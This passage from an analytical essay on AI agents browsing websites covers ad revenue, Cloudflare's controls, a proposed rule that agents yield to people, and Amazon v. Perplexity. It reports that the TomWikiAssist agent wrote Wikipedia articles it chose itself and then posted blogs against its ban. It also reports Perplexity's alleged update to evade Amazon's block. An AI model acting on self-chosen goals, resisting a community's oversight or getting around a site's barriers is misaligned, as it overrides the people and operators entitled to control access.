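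The simplest case is a page funded by display advertising, where advertisers pay each time the page shows someone their advert. Suppose a recipe page carries three adverts and each earns $5 per thousand showings. Each visit then earns 1.5 cents, and 10,000 visits a day earn $150. A visitor may also read a second recipe or sign up for the newsletter.

Suppose a thousand of those people send an agent for the list of ingredients. If the agent fetches only the page's text, the adverts never load and the site loses $15. If it uses a full browser, the adverts may load with nobody looking at them, and the advertiser pays for those views unless someone filters them out. Either way, the site still pays to serve the page.

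A shop like Amazon earns advertising money from sellers, who pay to have their products appear near the top of the search results, usually each time a shopper clicks. If an agent skips the sponsored listings and buys the cheapest suitable kettle, Amazon still makes a sale, but it loses the advertising fee and the chance to suggest other products. It also learns less about what the customer looked at before deciding.

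The best click figures come from search, where an AI summary now often answers the question on the results page. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter*, a Cloudflare post from July 2026, cites a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center. When Google showed a summary, users clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time, about half as often as without one, and clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. A thousand searches therefore lead to about 90 website visits when there is a summary, compared with roughly 160 when there isn't. At one and a half cents a visit, the sites together earn $1.35 instead of $2.40.

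That comparison probably overstates the effect of the summaries themselves. Google doesn't show them at random, and may show them more often for questions with short answers, where people were already less likely to click. Wikipedia offers better evidence. *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* (McKay and Spina, 2026) describes a study which found that traffic to English Wikipedia dropped quickly once Google launched summaries in English, and that traffic to other language editions fell as the summaries reached them. A general change in people's habits wouldn't follow Google's launch dates so closely.

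Both findings are about search summaries, though. Nobody seems to have measured how many visits sites lose to user-directed agents, and Jassy called these agents a very small part of Amazon's referral traffic. Losses from them are mostly a forecast for now, even if the mechanism is the same.

The usual objection to the advertising argument is that people have never been obliged to look at ads. Pattison and colleagues note that the law lets people use ad blockers, and they treat an agent as the equivalent of one. They also say the complaint is unconvincing when it comes from large platforms, which have been showing publishers' work to their own visitors for years.

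The example of ad blockers also supports site owners. Readers are free to block adverts, but many publishers then refuse to show them the article until they stop. Freedom to ignore an advert doesn't by itself give a reader a right to the page. To establish that right, Pattison and colleagues need their separate principle that a site must justify each restriction, and the dispute is over whether lost advertising could count as a justification.

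### Selling access instead of blocking

A site that loses money when agents visit can now charge them through several kinds of arrangement. Yelp's data licences are the clearest success. Publishers have made deals too. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, The New York Times has a multiyear agreement that brings its articles to Amazon's AI products, and The Atlantic has a partnership with OpenAI that also gives the magazine's product team a say in how OpenAI presents news. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, described the aim as innovation "built on permission and partnership" in an endorsement that Cloudflare published.

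Most sites are too small to negotiate with OpenAI, so Cloudflare tried to give them a way to charge crawlers. In July 2025 it opened a private test of a scheme called Pay Per Crawl. A site owner sets a flat price per request for the whole site, chooses which crawlers must pay it, and collects the money through the payment company Stripe, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025). When a crawler requests a page, the server can respond with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. If the crawler's operator is willing to pay, the crawler repeats the request with an added line accepting the charge, and gets the page.

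McKay and Spina wrote in August 2026 that pay-to-crawl models hadn't gained traction. Conroy concedes that a crawl is a crude measure of value, because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is now testing Pay Per Use. Its partner Ceramic pays site owners when their content appears in Ceramic's search results, and with You.com an agent can pay for a single piece of premium content when it needs it. Conroy calls all of this an experiment.

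The charge per request may suit user-directed agents better than the crawlers Cloudflare designed it for. When an agent fetches a recipe for one person, it makes one request for one reader, so the site could charge it one and a half cents and be no worse off than if the person had visited. Pattison and colleagues are also hopeful about such small payments because people have never liked deciding whether an article is worth three cents, and they could leave that decision to their agents. In *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September, Cloudflare promises site owners tools to charge for access and calls AI agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic.

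Payment works only if a site can turn away visitors who don't pay. An earlier Cloudflare scheme only let publishers state their preferences, and publishers who talked to Digiday about it worried that AI companies would keep using their work for free. Equal access could weaken publishers' position in the same way. It could also weaken Yelp's, since an AI company has less reason to license reviews that its users' agents are allowed to read for free. This is probably the site owners' best economic argument, and the reply that users never owed anyone their attention doesn't address it.

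### What Cloudflare blocks by default

By Conroy's count, more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, so Cloudflare's default settings matter. Many accounts of these defaults are out of date.

*Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) divided AI traffic into search, agents and training. It announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would by default block agents and training crawlers on new domains' pages that carry adverts. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advert is a sign the owner wanted a person to see the page. At the end of August, McKay and Spina were still expecting a change like this.

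But Cloudflare had already changed the plan on 21 August. Under the default Lee describes, a new domain starts with no blocks. An owner who ticks the statement "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain" gets a setting that disallows AI training but still allows agents. Cloudflare caused part of the confusion by leaving the July wording in its documentation, where Rijo found it in late September.

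Cloudflare's network lets agents in unless the site owner blocks them, either everywhere or only on pages with adverts. In November Cloudflare added separate controls for the most popular personal agents, announced in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), so owners no longer have to treat them all alike. Cloudflare sells bot management, and more choice for site owners is good for its business, but it's telling that the company left the choice to them.

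### TomWikiAssist and places meant for people

Wikipedia carries no adverts and anyone may edit it, so the reasons about money don't apply. In March 2026 its editors banned TomWikiAssist, an agent that had been writing about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one of the agent's new articles, about a site called Long Bets, as competent and formatted well enough to get past a casual check. Volunteers who review every new article recognised the style and flagged the article on 6 March.

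After the ban, the agent published several blog posts about it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a passage in which the agent says "I wrote those articles" and that the edits cited verifiable sources. If that is right, it's fair to ask what harm the edits did.

The volunteers answer that an agent can produce an article in minutes, but a person then has to spend time checking whether the sources exist and support what the article says. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's stronger rule on AI text, said in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day". Even if most of its articles were good, the volunteers would have to read them all to find the bad ones.

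Wikipedia adopted that rule on 20 March, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). The older guideline had only barred people from generating new articles from scratch. The new one lets editors use a model's suggestions for improving their own writing if they check them and the model adds no content of its own. A person who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT also breaks the rule. Equal access, read strictly, lets an agent do only what its user may do, so it would keep agents from posting generated text on Wikipedia and give the volunteers most of what they wanted.

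TomWikiAssist is a poor test of delegation. The agent said of the articles, "I chose them," so it's doubtful that it was carrying out anyone's request.

Some sites have a deeper reason to admit only people than saving reviewers' time. Members of a bereavement group come to talk to others who have lost someone, so even a considerate agent that makes no work for anyone would be out of place. Pattison and colleagues are right to want each such refusal justified, since if the label "human space" were enough, Amazon could apply it to its "carefully curated shopping experience". A fair dividing line may be whether visitors come for one another's company, which people buying a kettle don't.

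### What giving way would settle

A duty to yield addresses complaints about strain on servers, but the loudest objectors hardly mention strain. Kaba's letter doesn't claim that Comet slowed Amazon's servers. The costs it lists are for investigating Comet and building defences against it. Schwab stops dozens of attempted transfers a week, a negligible load for a broker's computers. Small sites that pay to serve automated visitors would probably gain the most, but McKay and Spina attribute most of that traffic to crawlers, and the proposal doesn't change the rules for crawlers.

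A duty to yield does little to address sites' other reasons for refusing agents. An agent that yields can still fall for a phishing email or place a wrong order. A recipe site that relies on advertising earns nothing when an agent reads its page, even at three in the morning, when the site has plenty of capacity. Paying the site would help more than yielding to its human visitors.

Wikipedia falls somewhere in between, because reviewers' attention is scarce, like server capacity. An agent could hold back its drafts whenever people's articles are waiting for review. But on a site with a permanent backlog, the agent would almost never get to submit anything, and a community that wants its articles written by people would still object if the backlog cleared.

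A duty to yield gives the restaurant part of what it wanted, since the last table on Friday goes to the person without the restaurant having to ban anyone. But if its owner also wants no agents on a quiet Tuesday, because she'd rather deal with customers herself, the duty doesn't help her.

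## The case for equal access with a duty to yield

Equal access and the duty to yield each have defenders, but nobody seems to have defended the two as one rule. This section therefore builds the case from separate work, whose authors might not accept the result.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this position on access. It argues that an agent should inherit its user's presumption of access, "no more, no less". A subscriber's agent could read the subscriber's articles without a second subscription, but it could not copy a million pages in bulk to resell them, because the subscriber may not do that either. Sites would limit agents' request rates instead of blocking agents by default, and each publisher would set its own limits and block only malicious behaviour. But the proposal does not give people priority, so an agent within its limit would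 compete with everyone else on equal terms.

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the duty to yield. It proposes that sites build a separate interface for agents, with a queue in which agents wait once a set number are already inside, so that people can use the site as usual. It doesn't call for equal access, though, and its interface might deliberately allow an agent fewer actions than a person has.

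The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, also wants to put people first. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) write that it needs to prioritise its contributors and "human access to knowledge". They are complaining about crawlers, but the same priority would work for agents too.

### Why people should go first

Websites mostly serve visitors first come, first served, which is fair enough among people because no one person can request very much. According to Bandara and colleagues, a site could always assume that a human visitor was a single individual, moving at human speed, reading for personal use and accountable for their actions. An agent that reads menus for its user is still reading for personal use, and its user can still be held accountable for it. But it works faster than a person, and it can be one of many.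 *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that an agent with more computing power can run ever-larger swarms.

Suppose a booking site can serve 1,000 pages a minute. On Friday evening 600 people are using it, each opening one page a minute, and another 50 users have sent agents that each try to open 20 a minute. (The twentyfold figure is a rough guess, since it comes from what platforms told Pattison and colleagues.) The people and agents together request 1,600 pages a minute. If the server answers requests as they arrive, about five in eight succeed, whoever sent them, so the 50 agents get about 625 pages and the 600 people get about 375.

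If the 600 people go first, each gets one page a minute, and the agents share the remaining 400 pages a minute, or eight each. An agent then takes two and a half minutes to do what it could have done in one, but it still gets pages eight times as fast as a person.

More servers would solve this problem, but they wouldn't help when there is only one of something, because an agent that checks every few seconds will nearly always get it before a person who checks at lunch. Pattison and colleagues also worry about an internet that has capacity to spare but moves so fast that people can hardly take part.

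Waiting also tends to inconvenience people less when an agent is browsing for them. Someone whose page won't load has to wait or give up, but an agent can try again in a few minutes while its user cooks dinner. There are plenty of exceptions, such as a user standing outside a restaurant, waiting for her agent to tell her whether to go in.

These arguments don't all support the same rule. The ones about numbers and speed are about excess, which a site could deal with by limiting each user's agents to a person's pace. A single agent that opens one page a minute takes no more than a person does. Only the argument about waiting gives a reason to put that agent behind a person, and it has the most exceptions.

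### Why agents should otherwise get in

Strain on a website varies, so a rule meant to deal with it can be limited to busy periods. At three in the morning, a booking site might be serving 40 pages a minute, and an agent that requests 20 more delays nobody. Any reason to refuse the agent then must be something other than strain, such as stolen accounts or lost advertising, and a duty to yield doesn't settle those disputes.

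Equal access and the duty to yield also make each other easier to accept. A site that has to admit agents will want some assurance that they won't crowd out its other customers. An agent's maker has little reason to let others go first unless the agent will eventually be served. Lù and colleagues also expect site owners to build interfaces for agents, partly because a managed queue spares them the work of coping with the extra traffic.

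Under the combined rule, an agent would also lose less by identifying itself, since it would get in but sometimes have to wait. But a disguised agent would still do better than a declared one at the busiest times, when going first is worth most, so some makers would still be tempted to disguise their agents.

### Robots on the sidewalk

Several US states already have almost the same rule for sidewalk delivery robots. Florida's is section 316.2071, *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (Florida Statutes, 2025), which dates from 2017. It gives the robot the same rights and duties as a pedestrian, except that the robot must yield to pedestrians and may not obstruct them or traffic without good reason.

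The statute adds conditions that make the rule enforceable. Each robot must carry a plate with a unique number and its operator's name and contact details. The operator must be actively controlling or monitoring it and hold at least $100,000 of liability insurance. Missouri's law, which CounselStack reproduces, allows robots on every sidewalk in the state at up to ten miles an hour, requires them to have an identifying number and forbids them to block public rights of way.

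The best counts of conflicts between robots and pedestrians come from outside Florida. Northern Arizona University's *Got robot delivery?* describes how Steven Gehrke and colleagues filmed ten places on its campus for a week. They called an encounter dangerous if a person and a robot crossed the same point within 1.5 seconds of each other. In 12 cases the gap was zero, meaning they collided. Most of the serious encounters happened when a robot crossed in front of a pedestrian or overtook one, and narrow paths made matters worse. Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young, writing in Policy Options, count 40 dangerous near-misses and 60 moderate ones that week, and say the robots were mostly to blame.

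In Seoul, people often yield to delivery robots. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes more than 120 hours of fieldwork in two districts, much of it spent walking beside the robots. The robots announced that they were delivering and asked people to let them pass, and people routinely did. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege". *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports that bystanders in studies across Europe, the US and South Korea similarly cleared a path for robots or adapted to their movements. In Tallinn, passers-by helped robots stuck in the snow.

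The Seoul fieldwork shows what may happen when a rule relies on courtesy, though it doesn't show Florida's rule failing, because Seoul's robots ran under special exemptions. People step aside because it is easy for them, and a machine that keeps coming gets the path by default. Something like this already happens on slow websites, where a person gives up after the third failed page and a program keeps retrying.

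Toronto's council banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in December 2021, after the city's accessibility committee raised safety concerns, and Ottawa soon restricted them too. Chicago has about 100 robots, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, under a pilot that lapses in May 2027 unless the city council acts. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reports a petition to pause the programme. Government Technology reports that, after two crashes in one week, a ward representative told reporters his constituents had overwhelmingly opposed expansion in a survey.

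The comparison with agents is weak in several ways. People can see that a robot is a robot, but a server may be unable to tell an agent from its user. The sidewalk is public, so a state can open it to robots without telling a shopkeeper whom to serve. A robot that gives way loses only a few seconds, and the customer who ordered the noodles isn't competing with the pedestrians for anything. But if an agent gives up the last table, its user loses that table to someone else.

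### Radios that must not interfere

Part 15 of the US Federal Communications Commission's rules covers radio equipment that people may use without a licence, such as Wi-Fi routers and Bluetooth headphones. These devices may transmit only if they cause no harmful interference and accept any interference they receive. Outside safety services, harmful interference means seriously degrading, obstructing or repeatedly interrupting an authorised radio service, so an unlicensed device doesn't have to stop transmitting whenever a licensed one is nearby.

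This has worked well. In 1985 the commission opened the bands that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth later used, and billions of devices now share them without anyone applying for permission. The rule closest to a duty to yield applies in the 5 GHz band, where some Wi-Fi channels overlap with radar. Before using one of those channels, a router must listen for radar for a minute. If it later detects radar, it must leave the channel within ten seconds and stay off for half an hour. The user's connection may drop briefly. The commission has fined wireless internet providers whose equipment interfered with weather radar near airports.

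Here manufacturers must build yielding into the equipment, which has to pass tests before it goes on sale. Nobody tests AI agents this way, and the maker of an agent that ignored a site's request to wait would face no comparable penalty.

Part 15 also ranks users on a different basis. Radar goes first because the government has authorised it to use those frequencies, although the radar operator and the person whose video call drops are both human. This helps the proposal in one respect. The law puts router users second without much complaint, because another channel is usually free and the interruption is short. Server capacity is similar, but the last table at a restaurant is not, because a person who yields it may not get another.

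### The person behind the agent

Bandara and colleagues treat a person and her agent as one unit when deciding access. If that's right, it's hard to see why she should wait behind everyone else. Suppose a nurse on a twelve-hour shift sends an agent to find a restaurant table, while someone with a free afternoon keeps refreshing the page himself. A duty to yield would put him first because he has time to sit there.

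The objection is stronger when the person an agent must yield to is someone else's assistant. Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will give ordinary people the kind of help the wealthy already buy. Under a duty to yield, though, an executive's secretary would go ahead of a nurse's agent because the secretary is a person.

One reply is that the secretary doesn't cause the problem the duty addresses. She is one person typing at an ordinary speed, so she can't crowd out hundreds of other customers. A weaker reply is that the nurse can always open the page herself, and her agent yields only because of how she chose to visit. That doesn't help her much if she is on a ward until eight. But when server capacity is short, her agent finishes its search a few minutes later, and she probably never finds out.

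The reply seems to fail when only one table is available. Giving priority to people at screens then partly favors those with free time or staff. The same is true of concert tickets and clinic appointments, where more may be at stake.

### Agents as assistive technology

Without software to help them, some disabled people can use a website only with difficulty or not at all. Lù and colleagues warn that regulators who forced the major providers to obey robots.txt would penalise agents that serve as assistive technology along with ordinary crawlers. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* makes the same complaint about blanket blocking. A duty to yield with no exceptions also harms disabled users, though less, because it lets them in but always later than other people.

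Measures that sites aim at programs often hinder people who depend on programs, as CAPTCHAs do. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, has long objected that CAPTCHAs shut out disabled people, such as those who can't see the picture. Lù and colleagues add that sites have made the tests more complex as agents have improved, which creates more barriers for people.

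On the sidewalk, concern for disabled people is a reason to make machines give way. MacGregor and Young recount how a delivery robot in Pittsburgh in 2019 kept a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk, leaving her in the street when the traffic light turned green. Online, a disabled person may have sent the agent, and in that case the same concern is a reason not to make it wait.

How a disabled person uses assistive software matters a good deal. A screen reader reads the page aloud while its user moves through it at her own pace. Someone who can't hold a mouse may tell an agent what to click, one step at a time, and watch it happen. Both are at the screen, and a slow page delays them as much as it would anyone else. A site could serve them as human visitors without asking about disability if it tested whether somebody is present and directing each step.

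That test leaves out people who hand the whole task to an agent because fatigue or poor memory makes a long form impossible for them. The agent is how they use the site. Making them wait behind everyone who can fill in the form unaided is hard to defend, so the duty to yield needs an exemption for them.

The exemption is awkward to run because asking for proof of a disability before serving a web page would be intrusive, but without proof any agent could claim it. For server capacity, a fairly simple solution is to let any agent claim the exemption, provided it keeps to a person's pace. Someone who wants to search 400 restaurants would have no use for it. This doesn't work for a restaurant's last table, because a false claim could win the table however slowly the agent moves.

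Better pages would reduce the number of people who need an exemption. Cloud Four's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* proposes a W3C principle that when an agent finds a page hard to use, developers should first look for a fix in HTML or in ARIA, the labels that tell assistive software what each part of a page does. Such a fix would help both the agent and people who use screen readers. The principle is sensible, but many pages have been hard to use with a screen reader for years.

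A priority rule also doesn't have to treat every automated visit alike. Stanford HAI's *Wikipedia in the Age of AI and Bots*, which announces a talk about Wikimedia's traffic, describes the aim of putting "human and mission-oriented access first", which suggests that some programs would get priority too.

### When most visitors send agents

Giving people at screens priority for server capacity takes less from other users as people at screens become rarer. The proposal assumes that agents are the newcomers, but suppose nine in ten of the booking site's users send one. If 1,000 users compete for 1,000 pages a minute and 100 of them are at a screen, those 100 get their 100 pages first. The agents share the remaining 900, one each, so their users lose nothing by yielding.

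The same calculation weighs against yielding when only one table is left. The one user in ten who visits the site personally would always beat the nine who send agents, and it would soon be worth hiring someone to click.

Whether that is an unfair privilege depends on who the tenth user is. It might be the executive with the secretary. It might equally be someone who can't afford a good agent or doesn't trust one with a bank card, and in that case going first looks more like protection. Bandara and colleagues want the web to move in phases towards publishing for agents first, and people who still visit in person would probably need some protection then.

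Nobody can say yet which it will be, so it would make sense to give the priority an end date. Chicago's robot pilot ends unless the council renews it, and a duty to yield could likewise lapse unless someone showed that it was still helping the people it was meant for.

### Narrower versions of the duty

The duty could apply only when a site measures strain. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page drew more than 2.8 million views in a day, which Wikimedia could handle. But many visitors played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Under this rule, agents would have had to yield only for that hour.

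Mueller and colleagues' account of the episode also shows the weakness of this version. The bandwidth Wikimedia spends on image and video downloads had grown by half since January 2024, largely because of scrapers, which left less room for a surge. A duty to yield that starts only when the connection fills up does nothing about that earlier growth. The site would also decide when to declare itself under strain, and a shop with its own agent to promote might do so more often than its traffic justified. Publishing the traffic measurements would help with that.

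Another version counts people instead of agents, giving every user an equal claim. On the Friday with 650 users and 1,000 pages a minute, that is about one and a half pages each. The 600 people at screens want only one each, so the remaining 400 pages go to the agents, which get eight each. Letting people go first gives the same result.

The two rules differ only when the site can't meet the needs of even the people at screens. If capacity falls to 520 pages a minute, equal claims give each of the 650 users four pages every five minutes. Letting people at screens go first gives those 600 slightly more and the agents nothing. In this example, counting people protects visitors at screens almost as well, and nobody gets more pages by running 20 agents instead of one. The nurse also gets a full share whether she visits the site herself or sends an agent.

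Limits per person are hard to enforce when each person can run several agents. A sample rule in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* lets an agent post at most ten times an hour, but someone with 20 agents can post 200 times an hour unless the site knows which agents belong to the same person. Web Bot Auth identifies only the company that operates the agent. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* presents x402 as more promising. In this payment protocol, the signature from a user's digital wallet shows who authorised the agent, but a person can open several wallets.

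Tighter identification would reduce users' privacy somewhat. Under the scheme that Bandara and colleagues propose, an agent could tell a site that its user is anonymous, which would protect the user but prevent the site from counting that user's agents. A site that serves anonymous visitors would need a way to learn that two agents have the same user without learning who that user is. Until it has one, it can fall back on the cruder rule of letting people who browse for themselves go first, but that works only if it can tell which visitors they are.

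## Whose visit is it in law?

Equal access gives an agent its user's rights, which makes sense only if the user is the one visiting the site. If the visitor is the company behind the agent, a site that turns it away is refusing a business it never agreed to deal with. American judges have begun to decide who the visitor is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorized access to computers. Congress passed the law in 1984 with hackers in mind, but it now lets a company sue an intruder who has cost it at least $5,000 in a year, and Amazon has used it to sue Perplexity.

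### Amazon v. Perplexity

According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet came out that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Comet shopped there anyway, and on 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed Comet's user-agent string to get past it.

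Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side while the case continues.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, after indicating at the hearing that the decision was close. She wrote that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and she thought only Amazon's authorization mattered. For the $5,000 loss, she cited the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy called her decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, and he repeats that criticism in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

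The ban never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it the following week (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and on 4 August three judges threw it out. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

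The lawsuit continues, because the appeal concerned only the injunction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. That could matter a good deal, because Perplexity won on a description of what its servers do.

### Why the judges treated the user as the visitor

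The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" as covering people and companies and called Comet's assistant a tool, so the visitor had to be either the customer or Perplexity.

To choose between them, they needed a definition of "access", which they took from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In that case, a Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, however bad his reason. It also described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or folder.

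Perplexity's servers don't enter Amazon's in that sense. Comet runs on the customer's computer, as Chrome does. When she asks the assistant to find a kettle, it sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only her browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The Ninth Circuit held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions are not "by themselves" access.

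Amazon argued that what matters is who directs the browser. Safari may fill in an address when its user reaches the checkout, but Comet gets there by following directions from Perplexity's servers. This is a reasonable point, and the judges didn't really refute it. They said that even if Amazon's reading of the CFAA was reasonable, the rule of lenity weighed against it. Under that rule, courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute even when a company uses it to sue. The judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, a customer who asked Comet to buy a kettle might be guilty of helping it.

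The judges decided that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers, so they did not rule on whether a customer's permission is enough when the site has said no. Chesney had answered that question, and the case for equal access depends on it.

The ruling also disposed of the claim under California's computer-access law, the CDAFA, at least for now. Amazon argued that the CDAFA defines access more broadly than the federal law does, and the judges accepted that it might. But like the federal law, it applies to a person who gains or causes access, and the judges thought that person was the user. The opinion doesn't decide state-law claims in contract or tort.

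The judges weren't persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm either. Amazon had repeated its complaint about Comet's choice of prices and delivery methods. The judges found this harm too abstract, and thought it unclear how far users would hold the assistant responsible for a worse shopping experience, since they had chosen to use it.

### If the agent runs on its maker's machines

Many agents don't work like Comet. When Google-Agent opens a page, for example, a Google computer sends the request. The Ninth Circuit explicitly limited its ruling to the record before it and left open whether, if the facts were different, Perplexity might control its assistant in a way that amounted to entry.

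An older case from the same court is less favorable to these agents. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. It used its visitors' Facebook logins with their consent, and as part of a promotion it sent messages to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses, but Power switched to others. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power had broken the CFAA by continuing after the letter, even though its users had consented. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which may throw him out despite the friend's permission.

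Power's lawyers didn't contest whether Power or its users had accessed the site, and in 2016 the court assumed it was Power. A maker of hosted agents could contest the point now. Someone who shops online using a rented computer in a data center is surely the shop's visitor, and the maker could argue that a hosted agent's browser is also the user's, even though it runs somewhere else.

Courts have both accepted and rejected a similar argument in copyright cases. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that customers of the cable company Cablevision, not the company, made the copies when they recorded programs on its remote machines. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Aereo, which let subscribers watch broadcast television online by assigning each of them a tiny antenna in its facilities, was itself performing the programs.

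Logins matter as much as location. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), about a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, the Ninth Circuit concluded that the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages open to anyone. A restaurant's booking page is usually open to anyone. Together the three cases suggest something like this, in the western states at least:

| Where the agent runs | Pages open to anyone | Pages behind a login |
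|---|---|---|
| On the user's computer | Probably no breach of the CFAA | Probably no breach by the agent's maker, on facts like Comet's |
| On its maker's machines | Probably no breach | Possible breach once the site has told the maker to stop |

This gives makers a reason to put their agents on users' own computers, where sites have the most trouble recognizing them. The distinction is also odd, because the customer wants the same kettle and the site receives much the same requests whichever machine the browser runs on.

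### Asking whose errand it was

Under Wu's presumption of authorization, a provider would inherit its user's permission unless it used the session for its own ends. Authorization would then depend on whose purposes the agent served instead of where the software ran.

This test sorts the cases fairly well. Comet passes when it buys a kettle, and so does a hosted agent that buys the same one. Power Ventures probably fails, because it used the messages it sent to people's friends to promote itself. Perplexity's earlier Buy with Pro feature is harder to classify, because it bought what people asked for but had no customer's login to use.

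An errand can serve more than the user's interests, though. An agent might buy the right kettle but also keep a record of the prices it saw, or favor shops that pay its maker a commission. Wu's test would then need a standard for how much self-interest is too much.

A test based on purpose also seems to bring back a question that the Supreme Court rejected in *Van Buren*. The sergeant in that case had a corrupt purpose, but the Court held that this didn't matter because the question was whether he was entitled to open the database. Wu's side could reply that the sergeant was undoubtedly the person at the keyboard, whereas here purpose helps to settle who the visitor is. That distinction seems fair, but a judge would have to accept it.

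Defenders of sites can go further and say that the test addresses the wrong question, because whom an agent serves doesn't settle whether a site must let it in. The man with the shotgun wanted to borrow his friend's jewelry, so he had come to the bank for himself. But the bank could surely have thrown him out even if he had been fetching the jewelry for his friend. Wu's presumption is best read as a rule about who is a hacker, and it is a poor guide to whom a site must admit.

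### What a site can still do

Under the August ruling, Amazon probably can't use hacking law to stop Perplexity, but it doesn't have to serve Comet. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through the terms its customers accept. The law firm Pearl Cohen expects future disputes to be mainly about contract.

In the *hiQ* case, for example, LinkedIn lost the argument about hacking in April 2022, but later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

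Amazon took this route against Meta's Muse. On the weekend of 19 September, Amazon began showing people who sent Muse to shop there a popup telling them that Muse's continued access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse and Meta had declined. Besides Muse's failure to identify itself, Amazon objected that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials and that it bypassed the personalization on Amazon's pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods".

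The popup's wording shows why contract is a weak tool here, since the people who agreed to the conditions are Amazon's customers. Amazon can close the account of a customer who breaks them, but few shops want to punish people for buying from them. California law would also let Amazon argue that an agent's maker, such as Meta or Perplexity, knowingly induced customers to break their agreement. Amazon would have to show that this harmed it, and the evidence of harm it gave the Ninth Circuit was thin.

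Terms of use also bind people less firmly on pages that don't require an account. In 2024 a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a data-collection company, from copying public pages while logged out. So a restaurant whose booking page is open to everyone can't rely much on its terms.

Sites may still put up whatever technical barriers they like, and for most sites these are the practical answer. But the legal position of agent makers that get around them has changed. If Perplexity did update Comet to evade Amazon's barrier, it probably didn't break the CFAA, and Amazon's remedy is to build a better barrier.

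Sites can also bring a claim under older tort law over the load that automated requests put on their servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), an auction-comparison site was sending eBay around 100,000 requests a day, about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. A federal judge ordered it to stop, treating the requests as trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. The judge accepted that the load was small but reasoned that if the court allowed it, others would do the same until eBay's service suffered.

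That reasoning would have made almost any unwelcome agent a trespasser. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about a former employee's emails to Intel's staff, California's supreme court narrowed the tort. The owner must now show that the visitor damaged or impaired the system, or was likely to. One agent looking for a table does neither, but ten thousand agents from one provider might at six on a Friday. The Ninth Circuit left tort claims open. An agent maker whose software backed off when the site slowed down would face much less legal risk from such a claim. No American court has imposed a duty to yield on agents, but this tort gives their makers some reason to have them yield anyway.

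### The AI AGENT Act

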